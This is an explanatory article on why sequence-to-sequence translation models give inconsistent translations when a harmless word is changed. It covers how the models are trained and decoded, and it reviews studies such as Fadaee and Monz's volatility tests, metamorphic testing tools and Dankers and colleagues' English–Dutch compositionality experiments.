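# Why sequence-to-sequence models fail on particular inputs, and whether such failures are inevitable

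## How sequence-to-sequence models are trained and how they produce a sentence

A sequence-to-sequence model is a neural network that takes in one string of text and produces another. Translation is the classic use, and most of the controlled evidence on how these models fail comes from it. In one example of such a failure, Fadaee and Monz (2020), in *The Unreasonable Volatility of Neural Machine Translation Models*, gave a German–English model four versions of the sentence "Ich bin erleichtert und bescheiden" (I am relieved and humble), differing only in where the word "sehr" (very) appears.

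| German input | Model's English output |
|---|---|
| Ich bin erleichtert und bescheiden | I am easier and modest |
| Ich bin erleichtert und sehr bescheiden | I am relieved and very modest |
| Ich bin sehr erleichtert und bescheiden | I am very much easier and modest |
| Ich bin sehr erleichtert und sehr bescheiden | I am very easy and very modest |

The second row is the original sentence, from the 2017 test set of WMT, a yearly translation competition. It is the only version in which the model translates "erleichtert" correctly. "Easier" is an understandable error, because the German verb "erleichtern" can also mean to make something easier. Oddly, removing "sehr" from the original causes this error, even though "sehr" modifies "bescheiden" and has no bearing on whether anyone is relieved. All four inputs are grammatical German, and none contains a rare word.

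Why do a few surrounding words matter so much to the translation of an unrelated word? And does the usual way of training these models, on a finite collection of examples, make such errors unavoidable? Answering these questions requires some background on how the models are trained and how they produce a sentence.

### Tokens

A model works with a fixed list of text units called tokens. Whole words make poor tokens because no list of words is complete. Early systems kept a few tens of thousands of common words and replaced the rest with an "unknown" symbol. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, split rare words into pieces instead. Their method, byte pair encoding, starts from single characters, counts every pair of neighbouring symbols in the training text, joins the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeats this a set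 number of times. On a toy dictionary of "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider", four merges produce the symbols "low" and a word-final "er". The model can then represent "lower", which is not in the dictionary, as "low" plus "er".

Common words become one token and rare words become several, and the splits don't necessarily match the word's meaningful parts. In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, Koehn and Knowles (2017) describe the word "einkesselte" (closed in on), which byte pair encoding split into "ein", "kes", "sel" and "te". The model's translation was "police stabbed him". Fadaee and Monz's model used 32,000 byte pair encoding merges.

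### Encoder, decoder and attention

The classic design has two halves. An encoder turns the source tokens into vectors (lists of numbers), and a decoder uses those vectors to write the output one token at a time. In the version that Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014) built for *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, the encoder squeezed the whole source sentence, however long, into 8,000 numbers. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected a bottleneck there and kept a separate vector for each source word. Before each output word, their decoder computes a weight for every source vector and adds the vectors up in those proportions:

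$$c_i=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}h_j$$

In this mechanism, called attention, $h_j$ is the vector for source word $j$, the weights $\alpha_{ij}$ sum to one, and the decoder uses $c_i$ to produce output word $i$.

The encoder reads the sentence in both directions, so each vector $h_j$ carries information about the whole sentence, especially the words near word $j$. Translation needs this context. In Bahdanau and colleagues' example, English "the man" becomes French "l'homme", and the choice between "le", "la", "les" and "l'" depends on the word after "the". A model that translated each word alone would be unaffected by "sehr", but it would translate too poorly to be useful.

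Fadaee and Monz's outputs come from a Transformer, the design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* and that later translation models mostly follow. The Transformer also applies attention within the source sentence. In each encoder layer, every position takes a weighted sum over all positions, so any word can influence any other in a single step, regardless of distance. The standard encoder has six such layers, and by the time the decoder uses the vector for "erleichtert", that vector may contain information from every other word, including "sehr". How much it contains depends on weights that the network learns, and no rule in the architecture confines the influence of "sehr" to the adjective it modifies.

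### The training loss

At each step the decoder gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and these add up to one. For a source sentence $x$ and an output $y$ with tokens $y_1$ to $y_T$, the probability of the whole output is the product of the steps:

$$P(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. This is the ordinary chain rule of probability and assumes nothing about language. A special end marker counts as a token, so the model also puts a probability on stopping.

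The training data are pairs of sentences with human translations. Vaswani and colleagues used about 4.5 million for English–German. Training adjusts the network's weights so that the human translations become as probable as possible, which is why it goes by the name of maximum-likelihood training. In practice programs minimise a sum of negative logarithms, which Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, write as

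$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\;\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}-\log P(y_t\mid x,y_{<t};\theta)$$

with $D$ for the corpus and $\theta$ for the weights.

Suppose the corpus pairs "Ich bin erleichtert" with "I am relieved", and a half-trained model gives the three correct tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. Ignoring the end marker and using natural logarithms, the loss is 0.105 + 0.223 + 1.204 = 1.532, which is also the negative logarithm of the product of the probabilities, 0.216. Nearly four fifths of the loss comes from "relieved", so training corrects that prediction most. If further training raises the probability of "relieved" to 0.6, the loss drops to 0.839.

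The loss does not depend on how the model distributes probability among the wrong tokens. At the third step, wrong tokens received 0.7 of the probability, and the loss for that step would be 1.204 whether all of it went to "easier" or was spread over thousands of words. The loss is also computed separately for each training pair, so no term compares the treatment of "erleichtert" in this sentence with its treatment in a near-copy that has an extra "sehr". If a model is consistent across the two, the consistency must come from something else, such as the architecture or the overlap between training examples.

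### Teacher forcing

During training, the decoder predicts each token from the preceding tokens of the human translation, not from its own output. At position four in a longer version of the example, its history is "I am relieved", even if the model would have written "I am easier" by itself. This practice is called teacher forcing, a term that *Professor Forcing* (2016) traces to Williams and Zipser in 1989. It suits the Transformer well because the full reference is available from the start, so the network can process all positions of a sentence at once, with a mask that hides later tokens from each position.

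When the model translates a new sentence, it has no reference translation, so the decoder must continue from its own tokens, right or wrong. Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015) warned in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* that this mismatch with training, known as exposure bias, can let early mistakes grow. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) describes a subtler problem, which Bachmann and Nagarajan identified in 2024. If the correct preceding tokens given to the model in training already contain part of the answer, the model can easily predict later tokens by copying, and the one early token that required planning ahead gets too little training signal.

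### Picking a sentence

A trained model only supplies probabilities, and a separate procedure has to turn them into a sentence. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, but this can miss the most probable sentence. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, and the best continuation of A has probability 0.5 while the best continuation of B has 0.9. Greedy decoding picks A, so its sentence has a probability of at most 0.30, while the best sentence starting with B has a probability of 0.36.

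Beam search keeps a small number of partial translations, extends each one by every possible token, discards all but the best few, and repeats until the remaining translations reach the end marker. With a beam of two, it would find the path through B. Fadaee and Monz used a beam of five. The gain over greedy decoding is usually modest. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) tested an English–German Transformer and measured a BLEU score (explained below) of 30.3 with a beam of ten and 29.3 with greedy decoding.

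A program cannot check every possible sentence, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more 20-token outputs than there are atoms in the observable universe. But each added token can only lower the probability of a partial translation, so the program can drop any branch that is already less probable than the best complete translation found so far. Stahlberg and Byrne used this method to find the most probable output for each of 2,169 test sentences. For 51.8% of them it was the empty string, and the BLEU score fell to 2.1. Beam search therefore works partly because it fails to find the most probable output. Koehn and Knowles had already seen signs of this in their tests, where the best beam width ranged from 4 to about 30, depending on the language pair, and wider beams made translations worse, mainly by making them too short.

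Greedy decoding and beam search involve no randomness, so the same weights and input always produce the same output. The four English sentences in the table therefore differ because "sehr" changed the model's probabilities. We can't tell from the outputs alone whether that change was large or tiny. If "relieved" and "easier" had nearly equal probabilities, a shift of one percentage point would be enough to reverse their ranking.

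### What BLEU and COMET measure

Two automatic scores are common in this literature. One of them, BLEU, measures how closely the wording of an output matches human reference translations. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002) describe the calculation in *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation*. BLEU takes the share of the output's single words that also occur in a reference, does the same for runs of two, three and four words, and combines the four shares in a geometric mean. Repeating a matching word earns no extra credit, and outputs shorter than the reference are penalized. Papers usually report BLEU on a scale of 0 to 100.

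In the first row of the table, the reference is "I am relieved and humble" and the model wrote "I am easier and modest", so three of five words match. "Easier" and "modest" count equally as misses, though only "easier" is a mistake. Much of this unfairness averages out over a whole test set. Papineni and colleagues compared five sets of Chinese–English translations, two of them by humans, and found a correlation of 0.99 between BLEU and the ratings of monolingual English speakers.

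BLEU does much worse on single sentences, which is part of the case for COMET. In *COMET*, Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network on human quality judgements, with the source, the output and a reference as its inputs. They tested it on pairs of translations that people had ranked. For English–German, BLEU's rank correlation was 0.248, which means it ranked a pair the same way people did about 62% of the time. The best COMET model reached 0.427, or about 71%.

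Neither score measures the "sehr" problem, because standard test sets consist of different sentences rather than near-copies of one sentence. A model can therefore score well and still switch between "relieved" and "easier". Fadaee and Monz's Transformer scored a respectable 32.1 BLEU on the 2017 test set.

### How the recipe has changed

Large language models now do much of the translating. *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?* (Peters and Martins, 2024) describes how older systems mostly learned from scratch, often on a single language pair, while newer ones start from large models with general training. Many of the newer systems have no separate encoder. The prompt contains an instruction, such as to translate from German to English, followed by the source sentence, and the model continues the text. The factorisation above still holds, with $x$ inside the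 prompt. According to *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), the organisers of the 2025 WMT competition gave language models whole documents this way and went paragraph by paragraph only when the first attempt failed.

Training now happens in stages. Pretraining applies the next-token loss to enormous amounts of web text, and instruction tuning applies the same loss to prompts paired with good answers. Reinforcement learning or preference training then uses the model's own complete answers, or pairs of better and worse answers, and raises the probability of those that a person or a scoring program prefers. *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes a typical case, in which the developers fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 models for 200,000 steps and then used several automatic quality metrics as rewards, along with a language model that penalised phrases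 no native speaker would produce. Some teams use no human translations in the last stage. *Reference-Free Post-Training of Open Large Language Models for Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026) reports training this way with only about 30,000 source sentences.

The gain from the last stage of training varies. In *Omnilingual MT* (2026), a project covering 1,600 languages, the score for translating single sentences into English on one benchmark rose from 0.725 after continued pretraining to 0.732 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.741 after reinforcement learning. Decoding has also changed. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition entry in which a language model generates a pool of candidate translations, and language-model judges compare them in pairs and vote.

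Changes in training make it harder to say whether such failures are inevitable. The 2020 model that wrote "I am easier and modest" was trained only with the likelihood loss. Current systems are trained first with that loss and then with rewards on whole outputs, so a proof that likelihood training must produce such errors would apply fully to the 2020 model but only partly to a 2026 system.

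## Translation errors triggered by a harmless one-word change

When a single "sehr" determines whether a model translates "erleichtert" correctly, the input can't be at fault, because every version of the sentence is good German. Fadaee and Monz call a model volatile if it behaves inconsistently across near-identical inputs. Volatility differs from sensitivity to noise, which earlier researchers had studied by damaging the input. Belinkov and Bisk, for instance, scrambled letters so that "noise" became "iones", and Lee and colleagues inserted random words at random places. Clean training text rarely contains anything like "iones", so a bad translation is not very surprising. In a test of volatility, the altered sentence is still grammatical, makes sense and contains only common words, so it should be about as easy to translate as the original.

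### Four small edits

To find out how common volatility is, Fadaee and Monz wrote four rules for editing sentences from the WMT test sets of 2013 to 2018.

| Edit | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Delete an adverb | Remove one of the 50 most frequent English adverbs, along with its German equivalent | Rome [now] has a Martin Luther Square |
| Change a number | Add between 1 and 5 | I landed 30 → 31 years ago |
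| Insert a word | Add a word that often fills the same gap in the WMT data | she is [also] the only person |
| Swap gender | Exchange "he" and "she" | He → She received considerable appreciation |

Each rule edits the reference translation in the same way as the source, so every variant has a matching reference. The insertion rule needs the most care, since a random word would usually spoil the grammar. For a candidate word $w$ between a pair of words $a\,b$ on its left and a pair $c\,d$ on its right, Fadaee and Monz computed

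$$P(w)=\frac{C(a\,b\,w\,c\,d)}{\sum_{v}C(a\,b\,v\,c\,d)}$$

where $C$ counts how often a phrase occurs in the WMT data and the sum runs over every word $v$ that fills the gap there. "Also" may go between "she is" and "the only" if it fills that gap often enough. The resulting five-word phrase therefore already occurs in the data, and nobody can blame the model's behaviour on an odd word combination. Fadaee and Monz left out negation, because a "not" can change the structure of the whole translation.

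The rules allow some bad sentences. Increasing the day in a date can produce "October 34th", although this barely makes the sentence harder to translate. Deleting a word can also disrupt German word order. If a sentence begins "Jetzt hat Rom" (now Rome has), deleting "jetzt" leaves "Hat Rom", which is how a question begins.

The rules produced about 10,000 variants. Fadaee and Monz translated them with a Transformer and a recurrent neural network (RNN), an older design that reads a sentence one token at a time. Both models had the same WMT training data, and the RNN scored about four BLEU points lower on the 2017 German–English test.

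### How much the translations changed

Fadaee and Monz first measured the changes automatically, using two numbers. One was the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions of subword tokens that turns one output into the other. The other was the span of change, the distance between the first and last places where the outputs differ. If a model simply replaced "43" with "45", the Levenshtein distance would be one or two and the span zero. They classed a change as major if both numbers exceeded 10 and as minor if both were below 10. Most changes were minor, but 18% of the RNN's variants and 13% of the Transformer's had major ones.

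Edit distance doesn't distinguish mistakes from paraphrases. In a sentence about two food writers, changing a book title from "97 Orchard" to "101 Orchard" also changed the translation's word order and replaced "the US" with "the United States" and "talks about" with "writes about". The annotators saw no difference in quality between the two translations.

The annotators judged 400 randomly chosen items, each with two versions of a sentence and their translations. They first marked how the translations differed, then ranked them for quality with the sources and references in view. They considered 71% of the RNN's changes and 68% of the Transformer's to be expected results of the edit. Most of the unexpected ones were paraphrases or words that the model had added or dropped. Quality differed between the two translations in 26% of cases for the RNN and 19% for the Transformer.

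According to Fadaee (2020), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Use of Context for Machine Translation*, the annotators were eight PhD students, and the task did not require them to know German, so they must have relied heavily on the reference translations. The sample is also small for comparing the two models. If half of the 400 items came from each model, chance alone could produce a gap of seven points.

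One published example is a news report about a bus accident that hurt eight people. The edit changed the number of elderly passengers from 43 to 45.

| German phrase | Transformer's output with 43 | Transformer's output with 45 |
|---|---|---|
| eines Reisebusses mit 43/45 Senioren als Fahrgästen | a coach with 43 senior citizens as passengers | a 45-year-old coach as a passenger |
| acht Menschen verletzt | eight people were injured | eight people were injured |
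| in Krummhörn (Landkreis Aurich) | in Krummaudin (County Aurich) | in the district of Aurich |

With 43, the model gets the main facts right but garbles the name of the town. With 45, it turns the number into the coach's age, leaves out the senior citizens, and describes the coach as the only passenger, so an English reader would probably take "coach" to mean a sports trainer. News text mentions many 45-year-olds, but that doesn't seem to explain the error, because 43-year-olds are just as ordinary. The second output also omits the town, though its "the district of Aurich" is a better translation than "County Aurich".

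### What the 19% does and doesn't measure

The Transformer's 19% includes edits that improved the translation as well as edits that made it worse, because the annotators ranked the two translations against each other. When the edit changes a number, there's little reason to expect the edited sentence to get the worse translation. If the differences went both ways equally often, an edit made the translation worse in about one case in ten.

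Some of the translations were already wrong before the edit. "Es ist ein anstrengendes Pensum" means that the workload is demanding, but the model translated it as "It's a demanding child". After Fadaee and Monz deleted "normalerweise" (usually) from a later clause, the model translated the same words as "It is a hard-to-use". The model is inconsistent here, but the edit didn't make a correct translation wrong.

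Automatic scores are an even poorer guide. In one of Fadaee's examples, a model translated "Mr Ivanov took up the post in December 2012" into German. Changing the year to 2013 raised the sentence's BLEU score from 22.78 to 43.67. The verb had changed from "hat … übernommen" to "nahm … auf", and "nahm" happens to be in the reference. The new translation was no better. Both outputs translate "post" as "Beitrag", which means a contribution rather than a job, and "übernommen" is if anything the better verb for taking over a job. Across all the sentences with changed numbers, the gap between a sentence's best and worst BLEU averaged 4.0 points for the RNN and 3.8 for the Transformer. Those averages are evidence of unstable wording, but only weak evidence of errors.

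There is also no human baseline. A translator who saw both bus sentences side by side would presumably reuse the first translation, but two translators working separately would word them differently. Such variation is normal in good human work. *Improving Term Evaluation in Machine Translation* (2026) compared human English–French translations with those of four medium-sized language models and found that, in academic prose, the humans varied their technical terms more than the models did, often for reasons of meaning. That study covered terms in ordinary texts, not near-copies of a sentence, so it can't supply the baseline. Without one, we can't tell how often annotators would prefer one of two good human translations, and some of the 19% may be such cases. Volatility is clearly real, and no competent translator would produce the 45-year-old coach, but the estimate of how often volatility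 does harm is rough.

### Consistency tests without reference translations

Software engineers already had a method for this kind of check. Metamorphic testing, which dates from 1998, compares a program's outputs on related inputs when nobody knows the correct output for any of them. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, give the general rule, which for two inputs is

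$$R_i(x_1,x_2)\Rightarrow R_o(f(x_1),f(x_2))$$

One way to test a program $f$ is to check a rule: if its inputs stand in relation $R_i$, its outputs should stand in relation $R_o$. For a translation system, $R_i$ could be "the sentences differ only in one number" and $R_o$ could be "the translations differ only in that number". If the translations break the rule, at least one of them is suspect. Testers need no reference translations and no access to the model's weights, so they can use this test on commercial systems.

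In *Testing Machine Translation via Referential Transparency*, He, Meister and Su (2020) kept a phrase fixed and varied the text around it. In functional programming, an expression is referentially transparent if a programmer can replace it with its value without changing the result. By analogy, they argue, a noun phrase should have a similar translation whether it stands alone or inside a sentence. Bing Microsoft Translator translated "a movie based on Bad Blood" correctly, but it translated "Holmes in a movie based on Bad Blood" into Chinese that means roughly "Holmes' blood becomes bad based on a movie".

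Their program, Purity, uses a parser to find noun phrases of at most ten words, at least three of them content words. It pairs each phrase with the full sentence and with any longer noun phrase around it, and sends both texts to the translation system. Then it counts the words in the short text's translation that are missing from the long text's translation:

$$\text{dist}=|\text{BoW}_{r}\setminus \text{BoW}_{con}|$$

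Here $r$ is the phrase, $con$ is the longer text, and BoW ("bag of words") is a list of the words in a text with their counts, ignoring order. For Chinese, the program counts characters instead of words. It reports the pair if the distance exceeds a chosen threshold.

He and colleagues tried this on 200 English sentences from CNN, with Chinese as the target language. With the threshold at zero, so that a single missing character was enough to report a pair, Purity found 123 wrong translations by Google Translate and 142 by Bing. These counts include translations of the 335 separate phrases Purity had extracted, so they are not the number of sentences mistranslated out of 200. The precision, meaning the share of reported pairs in which two of the researchers found an error in at least one translation, was 79.3% for Google and 78.3% for Bing.

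Most false alarms occurred because a word had more than one good translation, which also caused the trouble with edit distance. In "other parts of the world", for example, "parts" has two equally good Chinese translations, and Bing used one in the longer phrase and the other in the shorter. Raising the threshold to two characters removed most of these cases. Purity then reported 122 pairs for the two systems together, of which 115 contained real errors, compared with 331 of 420 at the lowest threshold.

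An error of this kind is not always a context-sensitive failure, since the system may have mistranslated the phrase on its own for lack of information that the full sentence would have supplied. He and colleagues also ran two older tools that replace one word in a sentence, much as Fadaee and Monz did, and both found errors in the same commercial systems. Most of the errors that only TransRepair, one of these older tools, found came from changing a number, such as "five" to "six". The three tools' findings overlapped very little. Purity alone found 207 wrong translations, while all three tools found only 14 in common.

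The choice of edit matters because a consistency test can't detect a mistake that the system makes in every version of a sentence. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Translation Testing via Syntactic Tree Pruning*, illustrate this with the sentence "A similarly affecting scene comes a little later in the movie." Google Translate treated "affecting" as "influencing" instead of "moving". Replacing "comes" with "occurs" or "appears" left the error in place, so a test based on those swaps would have missed it. Deleting "similarly" fixed it. This is the "sehr" problem in a widely used product, except that here removing the adverb helps.

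Zhang and colleagues' method deletes optional words and phrases while keeping the core of the sentence. From 1,200 English sentences, it found 5,073 wrong translations by Google and 5,100 by Bing. The totals are high because one sentence yields many shortened versions, each with its own translation. About 65% of the method's reports were correct, and the rest were false alarms.

### Deleting one character

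All these counts mix slight errors with serious ones. Shi, Grissom and Trinh (2022) focused on the serious ones in *Rare but Severe Neural Machine Translation Errors Induced by Minimal Deletion*. They trained Transformers on United Nations documents in English and Chinese, using single characters as tokens. They took 2,000 test sentences and kept those that a model translated well, with a sentence BLEU above 50. They deleted each character one at a time, translated the results, and inspected by hand any translation whose BLEU score had dropped below 10. Then they did the same with whole words. They counted an error as severe if the model failed to produce readable Chinese or English, left out much of the sentence, or wrote something unrelated.

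| Direction and training data | Severe errors after deleting a character | Severe errors after deleting a word |
|---|---|---|
| English–Chinese, 1 million sentences | 0.12% | 0.32% |
| English–Chinese, 10 million sentences | 0.11% | 0.18% |
| Chinese–English, 1 million sentences | 0.05% | 0.12% |
| Chinese–English, 10 million sentences | 0.007% | 0.11% |

The smallest figure comes from one error in 14,031 variants. Such errors can produce a translation unrelated to the source. When "Maternal breastfeeding" lost its first letter, a model wrote in Chinese about raising funds for UN peacekeeping. More training data lowered the error rate in every comparison but also brought in more untranslated English names. In all 33 severe errors that the larger English–Chinese model made after character deletions, it failed to produce readable Chinese, typically copying English into the output.

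This was a test of noise, since "aternal" isn't a word and deleting an arbitrary word often breaks the grammar. Even with damaged input, the error rates were far below Fadaee and Monz's 19%, mainly because Shi and colleagues counted only disasters. When a missing letter turned "health" into "heath", the model wrote "occupational ethics" for "occupational health", and they classed that as an ordinary word error. They never saw many smaller mistakes, because one wrong word in a long sentence leaves the BLEU score well above 10. The two studies are consistent if small edits fairly often make a word or phrase of the translation worse but very rarely ruin a whole sentence.

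### Tests of language-model translators

The systems in all these experiments date from 2022 or earlier, and nobody appears to have repeated Fadaee and Monz's test on large language models. Newer models tolerate typing errors better, but typing errors are noise in the input, which is a different problem from a harmless one-word change.

The closest substitute is *Cultivar*, a test set that Chen, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) built by replacing names and other local details in 200 sentences from FLORES, a standard multilingual test set, while keeping the sentence structure. They did this for 27 combinations of language and place and ran 32 open-weight models on both versions, always translating into English. For most models, BLEU rose or fell by less than two points. Models specialised for translation tended to lose more than general ones, and two models dropped by more than eight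 points, perhaps because they had overfitted to FLORES.

Small average shifts suggest that overall quality is stable, but individual translations may still be volatile. A model could translate half of the sentences better and half worse after the edits without changing its average. The edits also changed about four passages per sentence rather than a single word, and an unfamiliar place name can be harder to translate than a familiar one.

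*Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of sentences that differ in one word, but the change should alter the translation. In one pair, an analyst consulted the librarian because "she" or "he" knows a lot about books. Italian needs "la bibliotecaria" for a woman and "il bibliotecario" for a man. Under a measure introduced in *Are We Paying Attention to Her?* (2025), a model passes only if it gets both right. The best of three language models with 7 billion parameters passed 36.7% of the pairs, slightly below an older encoder–decoder model at 38.5%.

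Harmless edits can also change a language model's answer outside translation. Cho and colleagues ran about 560,000 metamorphic tests on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2. In one, paraphrasing the input changed GPT-4's answer on whether one statement follows from another. On average, 18% of the tests failed. The researchers checked 937 failures by hand and judged about 60% genuine, which would mean a real fault in roughly one test in nine. All three models are now well behind the best available.

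The most relevant numbers for current models come from a control condition in *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?* (Wu, Court and Elsner, 2026), a study of nine language models including GPT-5.5. The study put familiar Chinese nouns into suitable and unsuitable sentences, such as the word for "programmer" in a sentence about ripeness. The share of outputs with the noun's usual English translation fell from 85.56% in suitable sentences to 71.00% in unsuitable ones, and it fell in every model. The surrounding words clearly still influence how a model translates a common noun. But the unsuitable sentences were deliberately absurd, and a human translator might also suspect a misprint.

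## When a translation should depend on context and when it should not

A word's translation should often depend on the words around it. In "She hated bananas and she liked dates", the word "bananas" is a good reason to translate "dates" as the fruit ("dadels" in Dutch) rather than as days on a calendar ("data"). A translator that used the same Dutch word for "dates" everywhere would often be wrong. Sensitivity to context is therefore not in itself a fault, and calling "sehr" a harmless word requires some account of which words should be allowed to affect the translation of which others.

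### Local and global compositionality

Linguists usually start from the principle of compositionality. In Barbara Partee's 1984 version, the meaning of a compound expression is a function of what its parts mean and how the syntax combines them. The principle helps explain how people understand sentences they have never seen or heard. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, anyone who understands "the kitten sleeps" and can relate puppies to kittens also understands "the puppy sleeps".

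Partee's wording leaves a lot open, and Dankers, Bruni and Hupkes (2021), in *The Paradox of the Compositionality of Natural Language*, separate a strict reading from a loose one. On the strict reading, local compositionality, the meaning of an expression depends only on the meanings of its largest parts, as in arithmetic, where (3 + 5) is 8 wherever it occurs. If one word in a sentence changed, a translator that worked this way would change only the translation of that word, or at most of the smallest phrase around it. On the loose reading, global compositionality, the meanings of the parts can also depend on the rest of the sentence. Philosophers sometimes use "global" more narrowly, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004), where it means that the inner structure of the parts can matter, so that "book thieves steal" and "biblioklepts steal" might differ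 in meaning even if their subjects are synonyms. The wider sense is the useful one for translation.

"Dates" clearly needs global treatment, and so does "kicked the bucket". In "the child kicked the bucket off the pavement", the phrase is literal and a word-for-word translation is right. In most other sentences, it means that somebody died. A strictly local translator would have to translate the phrase the same way in both cases, so it would get one of them wrong.

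Semanticists defend the principle against such cases by saying that "I saw a crane pick up a steel beam" has two representations, one about a bird and one about a machine, and that world knowledge selects between them. This may save the theory, but a translation model still has to make the selection, because the Dutch word is "kraanvogel" for the bird and "kraan" for the machine.

At the other extreme are two unrelated sentences joined by "and". If "the poet criticises the king" is joined to "the farmer sees the lawyers cry", replacing "king" with "queen" is no reason to translate the second clause differently. Yet the sentence about bananas and dates also joins two clauses with "and", and there the first clause matters a great deal. So we can't tell from grammar alone whether context is relevant to translating a word. It depends on whether the other words carry any information about its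 meaning.

The translation of a longer noun phrase should rarely depend on context. He and colleagues inspected the 335 noun phrases their program extracted and judged that 319 should have similar translations in any context. The other 16 came from parsing mistakes, such as "foreign makers thanks", cut from a sentence where the next word was "to". The translation of a single word depends much more on context, and models can also use too little of it. Fadaee cites a German sentence saying that hedge fund "Anlagen" are not necessarily riskier than traditional "Anlagen". The model translated the first as "assets" and the second as "plants".

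Software testers look for both kinds of fault. Zhang and colleagues describe the rule that a phrase should keep its translation across contexts, and also a test based on the opposite rule, that sentences with different meanings should not receive the same translation.

### Consistency tests on English–Dutch models

Raunak, Kumar and Metze (2019), in *On Compositionality in Neural Machine Translation*, made an early attempt to measure unwanted dependence on context. Their small recurrent model scored 30.19 BLEU on 100 German sentences, but 27.50 when the same sentences were joined in pairs.

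In a much larger study, Dankers, Bruni and Hupkes trained Transformers on English–Dutch text, using about 1 million sentence pairs, 8.6 million, or the full 69 million. For each amount, they trained five models from different random starting points and averaged the results. The BLEU scores on a standard test set were 20.6, 24.4 and 25.8, respectively.

They then gave the models pairs of inputs that differed in one respect. In the noun-swap test, they replaced one noun in a sentence. In the conjunction test, they joined two sentences with "and", changed either one noun in the first sentence or the whole first sentence, and checked the translation of the second. In the synonym test, they swapped British and American terms that have the same Dutch translation, such as "aubergine" and "eggplant". Some inputs were short template sentences such as "The poet criticises the king", some were templates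 containing long phrases from real text, and some were entirely natural.

A pair of translations counted as consistent if the part that should stay the same did so word for word. For noun swaps, the two translations could differ by one word, plus any change of article (Dutch has "de" and "het").

| Test | 1 million pairs | 8.6 million pairs | 69 million pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject noun swapped, short template sentences | 73% | 84% | 84% |
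| Subject noun swapped, templates with long phrases | 63% | 66% | 64% |
| Natural second sentence, one noun changed in the first | 58% | 67% | 72% |
| Natural second sentence, first sentence replaced | 25% | 39% | 47% |
| Synonym swapped in natural text, whole translation | 37% | 52% | 63% |
| Synonym swapped in natural text, translation of the synonym only | 61% | 75% | 85% |

Even the models trained on the most data changed their translation of a natural second sentence more than half the time when the first sentence was replaced. But this measure counts any difference in wording as a change, so longer translations are more likely to change. If every word independently had a 2% chance of changing, 83% of nine-word translations would stay identical, but only 72% of sixteen-word ones would. Length, rather than greater instability, may therefore explain some of the gap between short templates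 and natural text.

More data made the models more consistent in nearly every test. Dankers and colleagues found this awkward for the usual view that compositionality lets a learner manage with few examples, because the models behaved more compositionally only after seeing many. Some gains were small. For noun swaps in the longer template sentences, sixty-four times as much data raised consistency by only one percentage point.

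### What the inconsistencies were

A low consistency score doesn't show whether the translations contain errors, so the researchers annotated 900 inconsistent pairs from the conjunction test. In 40% of cases, one translation contained an error that the other did not. Another 38% were rephrasings that were equally good or equally bad, 16% reflected an ambiguity in the English, and 6% were differences in formatting, mostly commas.

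Some of the errors look like the "erleichtert" case. In translating "The victim observes the leader, and the fathers carefully avoid the president", the model wrongly put the second Dutch verb at the end, as in a subordinate clause. When "king" replaced "leader", the word order was correct. Elsewhere a model translated "poets" correctly as "dichters" in one version of a sentence and as "de potten" (the pots) in the other. In the synonym test, "The child admires the king that eats the doughnut" was translated correctly, but when the spelling was "donut", the word was sometimes translated as "ezel" (donkey).

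The ambiguous cases are more of a problem than the label suggests. In "The friend wishes that the lawyers scream, and the victims …", the wish may or may not extend to the victims, and Dutch word order has to show which. But the edit only replaced "lawyers" with "directors", which is no reason to switch from one reading to the other.

Errors made up 59% of the inconsistencies for the models with the least data, 34% for the middle group and 27% for the models with the most. Models with more data were also more consistent overall. Averaged over all versions of the conjunction test, the share of inconsistent pairs was 48%, 34% and 30%. Multiplying the two sets of figures gives a rough estimate that the edit to the first sentence added or removed an error in the second in 28%, 12% and 8% of pairs. This improvement is larger than either set shows alone, and most of it came from the first eightfold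 increase in data.

The synonym test supports the same conclusion. Only 24% of its inconsistencies involved the synonym's own translation, so the swap mostly affected how other parts of the sentence were translated. Errors in those other parts made up 46% of inconsistencies with the smallest corpus, 18% with the middle one, and 22% with the largest.

### Is a correct rephrasing a failure?

Researchers disagree about whether anything has gone wrong when an irrelevant edit makes a model write "sporter" (sportsman) instead of "atleet" (athlete), since both translations are fine.

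Switching between two good wordings is arguably harmless. Someone who reads only one of the translations loses nothing, and it is strange for a consistency score to penalise a model for having both wordings available. He et al. counted pairs of translations that differed only in this way as false alarms.

Dankers and colleagues are more worried. They looked for a reason behind the rephrasings, such as a switch from British to American spelling that might justify a change of tone, but found none. They also point out that a rephrasing can easily become a mistake. The models translated "the single largest business establishment" with either "de grootste" (the largest) or "de enige grootste" (the only largest), and the second changes the meaning. Finally, they argue that if the translation of a phrase depends on distant and unrelated words, a model presumably needs more examples to learn that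 phrase.

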